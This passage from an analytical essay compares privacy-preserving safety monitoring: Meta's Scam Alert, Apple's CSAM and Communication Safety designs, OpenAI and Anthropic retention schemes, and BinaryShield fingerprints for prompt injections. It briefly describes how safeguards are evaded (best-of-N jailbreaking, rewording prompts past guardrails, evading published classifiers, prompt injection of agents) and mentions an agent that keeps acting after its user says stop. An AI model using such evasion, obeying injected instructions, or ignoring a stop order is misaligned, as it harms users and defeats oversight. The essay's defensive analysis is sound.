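The refusal in step 3 matters because Meta's server chooses the measurements. An employee who asked for a count with almost no noise, or for one covering five people, would get nothing back. However, Meta also writes the app that contains the limits and does not state them in its description. The company plans to let users see in the app what their phone sent and under which privacy settings.

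Meta says its servers cannot learn even that Scam Alert detected a scam unless the user reports it. This is true only while the enclaves are secure, because each phone sends out its counts in encrypted form. Meta accepts that enclaves can fail and designed the relay partly for that case. The relay hides who is sending, so an attacker who broke into one machine could not direct a chosen person's counts to it.

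### Giving everyone the same classifier

Scammers change their methods, so Meta wants to update the classifier without waiting for users to update the whole app. Anyone who controlled those updates could try to send one person a different model, trained to look for something other than scams.

Meta's defence begins before a new version goes out. Its server computes a digital fingerprint of each file in the model and lists the fingerprints in a document called a manifest. The internet company Cloudflare then signs the manifest's own fingerprint with a key that Meta does not hold. Phones can get the new version only after the signed fingerprint is in a public ledger.

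A phone requests the model through a relay, again with an anonymous credential, so the server cannot identify the requester. The phone then checks Cloudflare's signature, looks for a current entry in the ledger and compares every downloaded file with its listed fingerprint. If any check fails, it does not load the model.

Experiments need extra care, because Meta tests new versions on some users before others. Each phone assigns itself to a test group at random. Meta cannot shrink a group after publishing the experiment, and the app rejects groups below a minimum size.

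Researchers can obtain the classifier's weights and test which messages it flags. Users can turn on a log that records which messages the classifier flagged, whether a warning appeared and which version was running. Outsiders can therefore check a good deal, but not everything a sceptic would want to know about the app around the classifier. A scammer can also use the published weights to rewrite a message until the classifier no longer flags it. Meta plans to reward researchers who find systematic ways to evade the classifier.

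### Apple's Communication Safety

Apple's Communication Safety protects children in a similar way, and Apple receives even less information from it. The feature checks photos and videos that a child receives or is about to send, blurs those that seem to contain nudity, gore or violence, and offers ways to get help. Apple says it gets no indication when the feature detects something. This is very private, but it leaves Apple without a count that might show how often the classifier blurs innocent photos.

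It is also unclear who the feature's user is, because the child holds the phone but a parent controls its settings. According to TidBITS's *Communication Safety requires a Screen Time password in latest systems* (2024), Apple's first proposal, in 2021, would have let parents of children under 13 be notified when the child viewed or sent a sensitive image. Apple dropped the notification after feedback.

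Since 2024, however, a child under 13 whose parent has set a passcode cannot view the blurred image until the parent enters the passcode. Apple does not notify the parent, so a child who leaves the image blurred can keep the matter private, but one who wants to see it has to bring the parent the phone.

On devices running the 2026 versions of Apple's systems, a child who receives nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call can also report the sender to Apple. The report includes the image or video, and Apple may act against the sender's account or forward the report to the police. This is the most revealing signal a device can send, but the child being protected decides whether to send it.

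The history of Communication Safety gives some support to both sides of the argument over local detectors. It began in 2021 with nude images in Messages. Apple extended it to video and several other apps in 2023, and to gore and violence in 2026, and it is now on by default for everyone under 18. The range of content it detects has grown a great deal, but in those five years Apple has not added automatic reporting. Pressure for change may come from governments instead. MacRumors' *Apple Child Safety Features* describes a British plan, reported in December 2025, to encourage phone makers to block nude images unless users prove they are adults.

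### Filters built into language models

Scam Alert and Communication Safety examine what people send one another. The closest equivalents for on-device language models are the filters that Apple, Google and Microsoft supply with them, which check the user's prompts and the model's answers.

App developers reach Apple's on-device model through its Foundation Models framework. In Apple's 2025 talk for these developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a safety engineer explains that the filters, which Apple calls guardrails, check both the model's input and its output. The output check can catch harmful answers to prompts worded to get past the input check.

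When a guardrail blocks something, the framework returns an error to the app. The talk advises developers to explain the problem if the user asked for something, but says they can ignore the error if the feature started by itself. A user may therefore never learn that a guardrail blocked something. Apple depends on developers to report mistakes, which it asks them to do through its Feedback Assistant.

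Some of those mistakes appear on Apple's developer forum. In the thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a developer reports that the guardrails rejected a sentence about *Murderbot*, a science fiction series on Apple's streaming service. An Apple employee suggests rewording such prompts or filing a report. Another thread, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, is about a harmless sporting name that the guardrails blocked on iOS 27. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, Apple asks developers to include the prompt and, if they are comfortable sharing it, their language setting, because the guardrails vary with that setting. These complaints help Apple correct particular errors, but they cannot show how often the guardrails make mistakes or whether those mistakes affect speakers of some languages more than others.

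Google leaves even more of the responsibility for safety to app developers. They can send Gemini Nano free-form text and images and hold longer conversations with it, and Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes them solely responsible for the safety of their apps. AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs, so Google cannot later find out why a filter made a mistake.

Microsoft's Phi Silica is a small language model that apps on Windows can use. Microsoft's *Content moderation* describes a filter that looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can make it stricter for each category, for instance in an app for children, but they cannot let through the content it rates most severe. The *Phi Silica platform card* cautions that the filter may block harmless text that resembles a sensitive topic.

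Phi Silica sends no prompts or answers to Microsoft while it runs. But Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* advises app developers to monitor how often the filter intervenes, let users report bad answers and keep a way to switch the model off. Developers who follow this advice will collect safety telemetry, although Microsoft will not. The note tells developers to obey privacy law and not to log prompts without informed consent, but it does not recommend secure aggregation or differential privacy. Users therefore have to trust each app, as well as Windows, with their prompts.

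### Warnings from a local chatbot or agent

A chatbot on a laptop could use most of Scam Alert's design. The classifier would check prompts and answers instead of messages, and the warning would appear beside the answer. If the user agreed, the program could send the same two kinds of count through a similar relay and enclave.

A monitor that warns only the user is also one of the few kinds that might work with user-controlled models. Users could remove a monitor that reports them, but they would have no reason to remove one that helps them and tells nobody else, and they might install it themselves.

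However, a classifier for AI errors would be harder to build than one for scams. Scams follow patterns, and victims who later realise what happened can send Meta examples. A chatbot can be wrong about anything, and a user who never notices a false answer cannot report it. A checker small enough for a phone may not notice it either. In its talk, Apple advises developers not to rely on its on-device model for facts, and gives an example in which the model described a plain bagel as having a ton of toppings. A second model of the same size might well miss that error. Warnings would work better where the checker needs little knowledge of the world, for example when a summary contains a name or number that the original message does not.

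Warnings could be more useful for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or deleting files. WhatsApp pauses a suspicious chat before the user can type, and a monitor could similarly pause an agent before it takes an irreversible step. In its platform card, Microsoft urges caution with agents whose actions can't be undone.

Attackers can also manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Like a scam, the attack involves an outsider who tries to make the agent act against the user's interests. The user would want to know before the agent sent a password or payment.

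The monitor would still need a person to warn. An agent working overnight would have to stop and wait until morning, which would make it much less useful. If it stopped too often, users would start to approve its requests without reading them.

### When the user is the wrongdoer

All of this assumes that the user wants help. A person who asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent message already knows that the request is wrong, so they learn nothing from a warning. It may even help them, because they can reword the request until the warning disappears. A refusal is a bigger obstacle, but Microsoft acknowledges that its filters do not stop every attempt to bypass them, and a determined user can switch to an open-weight model without filters.

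The main reply is that much of the harm falls on users themselves. Americans lost $2.1 billion to social media scams in 2025, according to Fortune. That figure shows how much people lose when they would have welcomed a warning, though it does not measure harm from on-device models. Accidents also harm users. In a hypothetical example from Apple's talk, an app that invents bagel flavours suggests one containing nuts to someone who is allergic to them. A short allergy notice would help that person, but a report to Apple or the police would not.

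Users can also judge many warnings better than anyone else. They know whether they have ordered a parcel, or whether an unfamiliar number belongs to a cousin with a new phone. A vendor would need to read much more of their correspondence to find out.

False alarms also do less harm when only the user sees them. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 innocent messages a year on each phone and wrongly flags 1% of them. Each user would see ten needless warnings a year, which is a nuisance. If the same detector reported every match to a central office, 100 million phones would send it a billion false reports a year. A detector that warns only its user can therefore flag more doubtful cases, as long as the warnings are not so frequent that people begin to ignore them. Meta's technical description gives no accuracy figures for Scam Alert, so it is not yet possible to tell how close the feature is to that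 limit or how many scams it prevents.

Requiring people to opt in creates a further difficulty, because those who are confident they can recognise a scam may never turn the feature on. Google turns its message detector on by default, which reaches these people but gives them less say. This default seems easier to justify because the detector sends no automatic reports about anyone.

Self-harm is the hardest case among harms to the user. Some people in distress would welcome an offer of help, but others may dismiss every warning, and if only the user is warned, nobody else will know. Blocking the conversation could be worse if the person sees only an error message. In its talk, Apple recommends instructing the model to respond to negative prompts with empathy, and Communication Safety offers children a way to message an adult they trust. A chatbot could offer adults a similar option. This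 would help some people who hesitate to ask for help, but not those who refuse it.

The case for warning only the user is much weaker when the victim is someone other than the user. A person who uses a local model to make sexual images of a child can dismiss the warning and carry on, and the child has no say in whether anyone reports it.

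## The case for reporting individual misuse

Child-protection organisations focus on the individual child. To find a victim or stop an offender, someone has to learn which phone the abuse images came from, and even an accurate count of such images across a million phones doesn't provide that information. People who favour device-level flags usually accept that ordinary errors and minor misuse can stay private, but they want an exception for harms so grave that a single case justifies action.

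The Internet Watch Foundation makes a related argument about private messaging. It compiles lists of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and it wants services to check pictures against such lists on the device, before encryption hides them. Blocking a picture stops that copy from spreading, but reporting it can also lead police to the sender, and sometimes to a child who is still being abused. The foundation's analysts have found offenders training image models on photographs of real victims to make new pictures of the same children, so a local model can prolong the harm for years after the abuse has ended.

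Some offenders will avoid any phone that reports them, but experience with services that already search for abuse images suggests that many will not. In 2021 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received about 29 million. More than 22 million came from Facebook, which openly checked for known images. Apple, which did not check iCloud photo libraries, sent 160. These are counts of reports, not people, and Facebook estimated from a sample of 150 reported accounts that over three quarters had shared the material without malicious intent, some of them in outrage. Even so, many people evidently incriminate themselves on services that they could have known were checking for such images.

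### Levy and Robinson's argument

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, a 2022 paper by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, sets out the case at length. Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent, the intelligence agency GCHQ. The paper gives their own views, not government policy.

Levy and Robinson think the debate goes wrong when people weigh privacy as a whole against child safety as a whole. They divide online abuse into separate kinds of offence, such as offenders exchanging images, adults grooming children, and live-streamed abuse, and ask what a service would have to detect in each case and what could go wrong. A list of image fingerprints may work against the exchange of known images, but grooming leaves no known image to match, so for grooming they discuss language models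 that would run on the phone and look for warning signs in a conversation.

In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received just over 100,000 reports from the American clearing house and passed about 20,000 to local police. Together with other intelligence, these reports contributed to more than 6,500 arrests and voluntary interviews, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children.

Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of the situations they examined. This is weaker than showing that a particular design is safe, and they accept that more work is needed. Their figures are good evidence that reports about individuals protect children. But companies produced those reports mostly by examining content on their own servers, so the figures don't measure how well detection on a phone would work.

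### How Apple planned to report known images

Apple had already published a detailed design for a phone in August 2021. It would have checked photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when an iPhone uploaded them to iCloud Photos. This was client-side scanning of stored photos, not monitoring of an AI model, but it remains the most carefully specified device-level flag that a phone maker has proposed. Apple's *CSAM Detection Technical Summary* (2021) and *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) describe the following steps:

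1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash. Unlike an ordinary file fingerprint, this one is meant to stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture.
2. Apple builds a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. It includes only those that at least two child-safety organisations, working under different governments, have supplied. Apple then scrambles, or "blinds", each entry with a secret that only its servers hold, and ships the blinded list inside the operating system.
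3. The phone uses the photo's fingerprint to find a position in the blinded list, and uses whatever it finds there to derive an encryption key. Every position contains something, so the phone cannot tell whether the photo matched.
4. The phone produces a "safety voucher" containing the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo, locked in two layers of encryption. It uploads the voucher with the photo. Apple's server can open the outer layer only if the photo matched.
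5. The inner layer stays locked until an account has accumulated enough matches. Apple expected to begin with a threshold of 30.
6. Once an account passes the threshold, the server can open its matching vouchers. A second, independent fingerprinting program checks the small copies, and then Apple employees look at them. If they confirm the match, Apple disables the account and reports it to the American clearing house. The user can appeal.

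Step 5 relies on secret sharing, a way to split a key into pieces that are useless until someone collects enough of them. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Similarly, 30 points determine a polynomial curve of degree 29. The phone chooses such a curve whose value at zero is its inner key, and puts one point of the curve into each voucher. With 29 points, every possible key still fits equally well, so the server can't calculate the right one until it has 30.

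If Apple's server could open the outer layer of seven vouchers, Apple would still learn that the account had seven matches. To prevent this, phones would sometimes send artificial vouchers that looked like matches. Apple could not tell these from real matches until the account passed the threshold.

Apple said it aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion per year. In tests on 100 million photos that were not abuse images, NeuralHash produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, when it set the threshold at 30 matches. At that rate, an account that uploaded five million photos in a year would average five false matches, and if errors were independent, its chance of reaching 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

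The assumption that false matches are independent matters a lot, because a burst of near-identical photos could all match by mistake, and an attacker could create false matches on purpose. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple had planned the second fingerprinting program and the human review partly for such cases, so the target for wrongful reports did not depend on NeuralHash alone.

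### Why Apple withdrew it

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, citing feedback from customers, researchers and advocacy groups, and abandoned it in December 2022. On the same day, it announced an option that lets users encrypt their iCloud photos so that Apple cannot read them.

Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, pressed it to revive the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that a system that searches for one kind of content could create demand to search for others, including in encrypted messages.

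Security researchers had raised much the same objection from the start. Apple first answered by promising to refuse government demands to extend the list. By 2023 it no longer seemed to think this was enough, even though nobody had found a way to read a voucher below the threshold. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against the cryptography but much better evidence about the policy problem, because Apple had the most reason to defend the design. The original problem remains, because Apple also can't search a user's iCloud library for known abuse images on its servers if the user turns on the new encryption.

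### Misuse spread across many requests

A single photo can be illegal, so Apple required several matches only to guard against error. AI companies give a different reason for looking at an individual's record. They argue that some serious misuse consists of requests that look harmless one at a time.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned cyberattack.

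Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a more mechanical example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. A filter that doesn't store prompts after checking them would treat the 300th attempt the same way as the first.

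Reading a record can also reveal malfunctions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A reviewer would need to see the user's instruction as well as the later action to recognise this failure.

These examples make a strong case for some kind of memory, but they do not by themselves establish who should hold it. Since June 2026, the two companies have tried several arrangements, all for models that run in the cloud.

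### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI offers some business customers zero data retention, which means it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Its safety checks for these customers used to examine each interaction separately. On 19 August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content.

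The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI also said it was developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems review the stored interactions together. If they find a likely risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the content. A customer who thinks the flag is wrong can check its records and choose to share them in an appeal.

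OpenAI is promising only that its employees will not read the content, because software still has to read it to judge it. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that this software can discard the data after analysis and keep only the signals.

The signal is like a device-level flag without content, except that it applies to a customer. Such flags normally create pressure to collect more data, but this one avoids much of that pressure because someone who can check the evidence already has it. A company's security team can find out whether an employee was testing the firm's own defences or a thief was using stolen credentials. OpenAI doesn't need to see either conversation unless the two sides disagree.

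OpenAI's system is designed not to show content to staff, with one exception for the crime that child-protection groups care about most. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

Under an arrangement called Private Retention, which received less attention in August, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models after written notice. It then keeps the content in encrypted logs on servers it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI's guide to data controls does not mention customer-held keys in its description of these logs. For Private Retention, the guide now refers customers to Appendix A of a technical white paper that OpenAI promised for September.

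A further arrangement, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI see more than a category and severity. OpenAI may impose it, again after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged as a possible violation. A customer who starts with the most private arrangement can therefore end up with a much less private one. This seems a sensible way to investigate a serious threat, but it means that OpenAI's own policy partly determines what it can see.

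In November, OpenAI began testing a related feature, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the feature isolates customers' data while the model is running, using confidential computing, which includes enclaves. OpenAI now sells Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as one package for businesses.

In the abstract of the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists several unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Incidents are especially awkward because engineers who need to understand an attack quickly may be unable to read the conversations in which it took place.

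### Anthropic's 30-day retention

Anthropic at first chose to hold the data itself. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its strongest models, including for businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule. The latest two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came under it in November.

By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

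Retaining conversations gives investigators far more information than a category and a severity. They can read the flagged conversation, compare it with others from different accounts, and find out how an attack worked. The drawback is that an outside company holds a month of every customer's prompts, nearly all of them innocent. Anthropic expected the retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but wrote in a risk report that it considered the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

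The expectation about customers proved correct. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's system as an attempt to win customers who disliked Anthropic's rule. Many of those customers work in banking, law or health care, where regulations restrict who may see certain records.

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. They send flags directly to the customer, whose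 staff review them so that no Anthropic employee has to.

The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* now lists it among the available arrangements. In the meantime, eligible customers may use some of the strongest models for internal applications with no retention.

That interim concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic may have judged, reasonably, that a large bank using a model internally is less dangerous than an unknown customer. But if so, the need for a record depends on who the user is, and a rule for everyone requires further argument. Under the concession, Anthropic's filters still check each of these customers' requests in real time.

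Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how many attacks single-request checks would miss but the longer record reveals. Their examples make it very plausible that some such attacks exist, but without a figure it's hard to say how much privacy the extra detection is worth, and harder still to apply the answer to phones.

### BinaryShield's noisy fingerprints

Both companies' systems depend on somebody storing the conversation. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a Microsoft team's attempt to share a warning about a suspicious prompt without sharing the prompt itself. The paper considers a company that runs several AI services under separate privacy rules. If one service detects a prompt injection, it cannot send the text to the others, which may face the same attack for months without detecting it.

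BinaryShield turns the suspicious text into a fingerprint in four stages. It first replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. It then converts the remaining text into an embedding, which has 768 numbers in one version. BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for positive and 0 otherwise. Finally, it flips some of these bits at random. It keeps each bit with probability

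*p* = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where α sets the amount of noise. In the main tests α was 2, so the system kept each bit with a probability of about 88% and flipped about 92 of the 768.

The other services fingerprint their own logged prompts in the same way and look for any fingerprints that differ in only a few places. They report back the number of matches but not the prompts.

Gill and colleagues tested whether this works when an attacker rewords a prompt. They used a language model to paraphrase known attacks, then used BinaryShield to match each paraphrase with its original. BinaryShield found 95% of the true pairs, and 92% of the pairs it reported were correct. SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, found 80% of the true pairs, and 75% of the pairs it reported were correct. However, half of the test pairs were attacks. Attacks are rare in real logs, so a larger share of the reported matches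 there would be false.

A second test mixed the attacks with real chatbot conversations in a collection of 100,000 entries. BinaryShield ranked the right entry first in 79.2% of searches and among the first five in 92.9%. The original embeddings, which offer no privacy, ranked it first in 85.3%. On a collection of 50,000, stronger noise (α = 1) reduced BinaryShield's figure to 44%, and at α = 0.1 it found nothing.

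These results measure how well BinaryShield recognises an attack that another detector has already flagged, not how well detectors find attacks in the first place. When the researchers tested a commercial detector on 500 of the original attacks, it caught 80.4%.

The privacy protection is much weaker than the small value of α suggests, because α applies to each bit. The guarantee for a whole 768-bit fingerprint can be as loose as ε = 1,536, compared with about 1.1 per week in Google's keyboard system. A recipient can also test a guess at the prompt, because the fingerprint of a correct guess would differ from the noisy one in about 92 bits, while two random fingerprints differ in about 384. Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. The weak protection may not matter much for text that an attacker wrote and sent to thousands of people,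 but it matters a great deal if the detector has flagged somebody's private question by mistake.

### Which parts would work on a phone

Apple designed its image matching for phones, so it would need the least adaptation. An on-device image editor could use it to compare the pictures a user provides with a list of known abuse images, and detect when the user starts from one of them. Matching could not recognise a newly generated image, because no list contains it yet. A vendor would need a classifier to judge what a new image shows, and the classifier would make more mistakes than matching does with copies of known images.

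Apple's threshold would also protect people less well in that setting. It makes wrongful reports extremely unlikely only if false matches are independent of each other. A text classifier that wrongly flags a crime novelist's first chapter will probably flag the next 29 too, so a threshold of 30 would only delay the false report.

There is also no upload to attach a voucher to, because prompts to an on-device model stay on the device. Apple's plan applied to photos being uploaded to its servers, and a user could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. A vendor that wanted vouchers for prompts would have to create a new connection, for data that users may have chosen an on-device model to protect.

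Reviewing a long record is technically possible. A phone could keep its own encrypted history and have a small model read it overnight, or send the history to a larger model in an enclave, as Google's Recorder does with transcripts. The enclave would then have to release a flag about one phone instead of a noisy total over many. Neither method would easily find an attacker who spreads the work over several devices or accounts, which is one of the patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic most want to detect. To find such an attacker, someone would have to link records from different phones.

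The customer's role is the hardest part of the cloud systems to transfer to on-device AI. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work because the customer is usually an organisation that stands between the AI company and the person typing, holds the evidence and has its own reasons to investigate. On a personal phone, the customer is also the suspect. A guilty user who alone holds the record can delete it, and an alert sent to that user only warns them. If somebody else holds the record, the main privacy benefit is lost. A laptop that an employer owns and manages is closer to the cloud case, and a similar system could work there, with flags going to the firm's security team. It is harder to say which outside body could take that role for everyone else.

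BinaryShield could be useful on phones if they mostly received fingerprints instead of sending them. A 768-bit fingerprint takes up 96 bytes, so a list of a million known attacks would need about 96 megabytes. A phone could download the list, compare it with the web pages and emails that an agent reads, and pause the agent when something matched. It could also report fingerprints of new attacks found in those pages and emails, without including what the user had typed. Such a report would concern an attack on the user instead of the user's own conduct. However, emails can also contain private information, and a recipient could use the fingerprint to test guesses about what an email said.

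## The case against any reporting from personal devices

Nearly all the designs described so far put a program on the user's device that examines what the user does there. They differ mainly in what other people learn from it. Some security researchers think that limiting what others learn offers too little protection, because whoever controls the program can later change what it looks for and who receives its reports. On this view, the safest rule is that personal devices report nothing about how people use them.

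*Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against any reporting from personal devices. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of the cryptography that protects internet traffic. They wrote the first version in 2021, the year Apple announced its plan to check photos for known abuse images.

"Bugs in Our Pockets" is about client-side scanning of photos, messages and files, not the monitoring of AI models. It concludes that no design would substantially help the police without seriously endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people. According to the paper, this analysis holds whoever receives the alert, even if the phone only warns its user. The paper does not discuss population totals, and some of its arguments apply much more widely than others.

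### Interception on the device

Police normally need a judge's permission to tap a suspect's phone line, and the average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Abelson and colleagues regard this expense as a safeguard, since it forces investigators to choose whom they listen to. A scanner built into an operating system removes that safeguard because, once the software exists, searching another million phones costs very little and requires no suspicion of their owners.

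The 2021 version of *Bugs in our Pockets* calls client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". Encrypting a message in transit does little good if a program on the device has already searched it for someone else. The researchers want the law to treat scanning like wiretapping, so that a country that forbids bulk interception would also forbid scanning everyone's device.

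The objection to scanning is to the search itself, so it applies even if innocent users reveal nothing, as supporters can argue. Apple's servers, for example, could not have read any photo from an account with only a few matches. But if police went through every house in a city and kept notes only on those with stolen goods, they would still have searched the homes of innocent people.

The comparison with wiretapping fits device-level flags best, because someone other than the user decides what to look for and learns what a particular person has done. A population total is more like a survey, since an outsider still chooses the question but the answer doesn't concern anyone in particular. Google's Recorder system comes closer to interception than a simple count does, because whole transcripts leave the phone in encrypted form. However, Google asks Recorder users for permission first, which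 does not happen with a wiretap.

A warning that only the user sees intercepts nothing. Abelson and colleagues contrast scanning with antivirus programs and ad blockers, which also examine a device's contents but do so to protect its user. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that it doesn't matter who receives the alert. They probably mean warnings that someone else imposes, since they describe client-side scanning as outside the user's control. If so, WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which users turn on themselves, belongs with antivirus software, but a warning that users couldn't switch off would not.

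### A target list that nobody can inspect

An outsider would have to see a scanner's list of targets to find out what it looks for. This is nearly impossible for child abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in many countries, so only a few organisations can lawfully keep them and compile their fingerprints. Publishing the fingerprints could also hurt victims. Abelson and colleagues cite a researcher who turned fingerprints from Microsoft's PhotoDNA program back into 26-by-26-pixel thumbnails, which can be enough to identify a person. Using a classifier instead of a list doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes recover training pictures from a classifier on their own phone.

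Secrecy makes tampering hard to detect. Suppose a government wants to find everyone who has a certain photo of a protest. Its agents could take a real abuse image, alter it until it has the same fingerprint as the protest photo, and send it to the organisation that compiles the list. The staff would see an abuse image and add its fingerprint. Phones would then flag the protest photo as well. An auditor who checked the list would find a genuine abuse image behind every entry.

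Apple tried to prevent abuse of the list by requiring each fingerprint to come from two child-safety organisations under different governments. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same entries. They also doubt that Apple would always defend the rule, since it had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company. As a further safeguard, Apple employees would review matches before reporting anyone. They would recognise a protest photo, so the attack would fail unless the government could influence them too.

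This argument is weak where a vendor can publish what it is looking for. Meta lets researchers examine Scam Alert's classifier, and a vendor has no reason to hide a test for wrong names in summaries. But a vendor that counted requests for illegal images would have to keep at least part of its classifier secret. Secrecy could also arise in the Recorder system, where Google can change the question without changing the published policy.

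Adding noise to a total protects each person but not necessarily the group. A government could learn that a protest photo was popular in one city and send police there without knowing whose phones held it. The argument about secret targets therefore applies to some population totals, even when the noise protects individuals as intended.

### The same scanner for other targets

A fingerprint-matching program compares numbers computed from images with a supplied list, without identifying what the images show, so whoever supplies the list decides what the program finds. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy restricts such a scanner to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it to text, voice or video.

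Opponents expect some of the pressure to expand scanning to come from demands that many people would sympathise with. A court might order that phones block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to have their material blocked too. The American clearing house for abuse reports also looks for missing children, so it might want the scanner to recognise faces. A company that sells phones in a country or employs people there would eventually have to comply with that government's demands. In November 2025, researchers objected when EU lawmakers extended a scanning proposal from links, pictures and videos to text, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* (2025).

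The paper's most alarming example is Green Dam, a program that China required on all PCs sold there from 2009. It was advertised as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam proves that one program can do both jobs. It is weaker evidence that a child-safety scanner in a democracy would come to be used for political surveillance, because an authoritarian government ordered Green Dam.

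Supporters of matching known abuse images on phones, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, can reply that such a program only checks whether a picture is a copy of one that analysts have already examined. It does not judge whether a family's beach photo looks suspicious, and it cannot read the message sent with it. Apple made a similar case for its 2021 plan, which it presented as limited to images illegal under international treaty.

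This is a fair description of the software on the day it ships, apart from accidental matches. It also weakens the comparison with wiretapping, because a fingerprint check reveals far less about an innocent person than a program that interprets their messages. But it doesn't address the worry about later use, since the program would work equally well with a list of protest photos.

Scanning is also harder to defend for on-device AI than for photo storage, because supporters could no longer say that the program looks only for copies of known material. Newly generated pictures are not on any list of such material, so a vendor would need a classifier that judges every picture. To find dangerous requests, it would need one that reads every prompt.

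### From a harmless design to a harmful one

A critic can argue that warnings and totals, though they look much safer than flags, make flags easier to add later. A warning system puts a detector on the phone, and an update could make it report what it finds. A system for totals sends results out, and an update could reduce the noise or attach an account name. Abelson and colleagues make this point about Apple's design, saying that only a small change would let the phone report any targeted picture, including one the user never meant to share or back up.

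Building a scanner could also change a company's legal position. A company without a scanner can tell a court that it would have to build one and weaken its product. Once it has built one for a good purpose, it can no longer say that scanning is impossible. The paper predicts that people will find reasons to use a capability once it exists.

Taken literally, this argument would also be a reason to oppose spam filters. A phone's built-in language model is already far more flexible than a spam filter, because the vendor could instruct it to classify almost any text. Adding a scam warning to a phone with such a model does little to increase the vendor's ability to search the phone.

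Such a phone may still lack a way to report the results, so opponents of surveillance have more reason to resist a new reporting channel than a new local warning. They might also distinguish between channels. A company whose servers can read only the sum of many phones' numbers would have to redesign the system to learn about one person. It would have less to change if a program in an enclave already read individual transcripts. In both cases the company writes the phone's software and could replace the safe version, but changing the system that reads only sums would be a larger step and harder to pass off as routine.

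### New ways to attack a phone

Every scanner also adds software that can have bugs. Green Dam had a bug that let any website its user visited take control of the computer. The danger depends on where the scanner runs. A scanner inside a single app can access only what that app can, but one inside the operating system could copy any file, record passwords or turn on the microphone, and so could an attacker who took it over.

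Attackers could also target the people and servers behind the scanner. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging app that drug dealers used, by subverting its update server and sending out a doctored version. Abelson and colleagues point out that a scanning system adds parties that phone owners must trust, including whoever compiles the target list.

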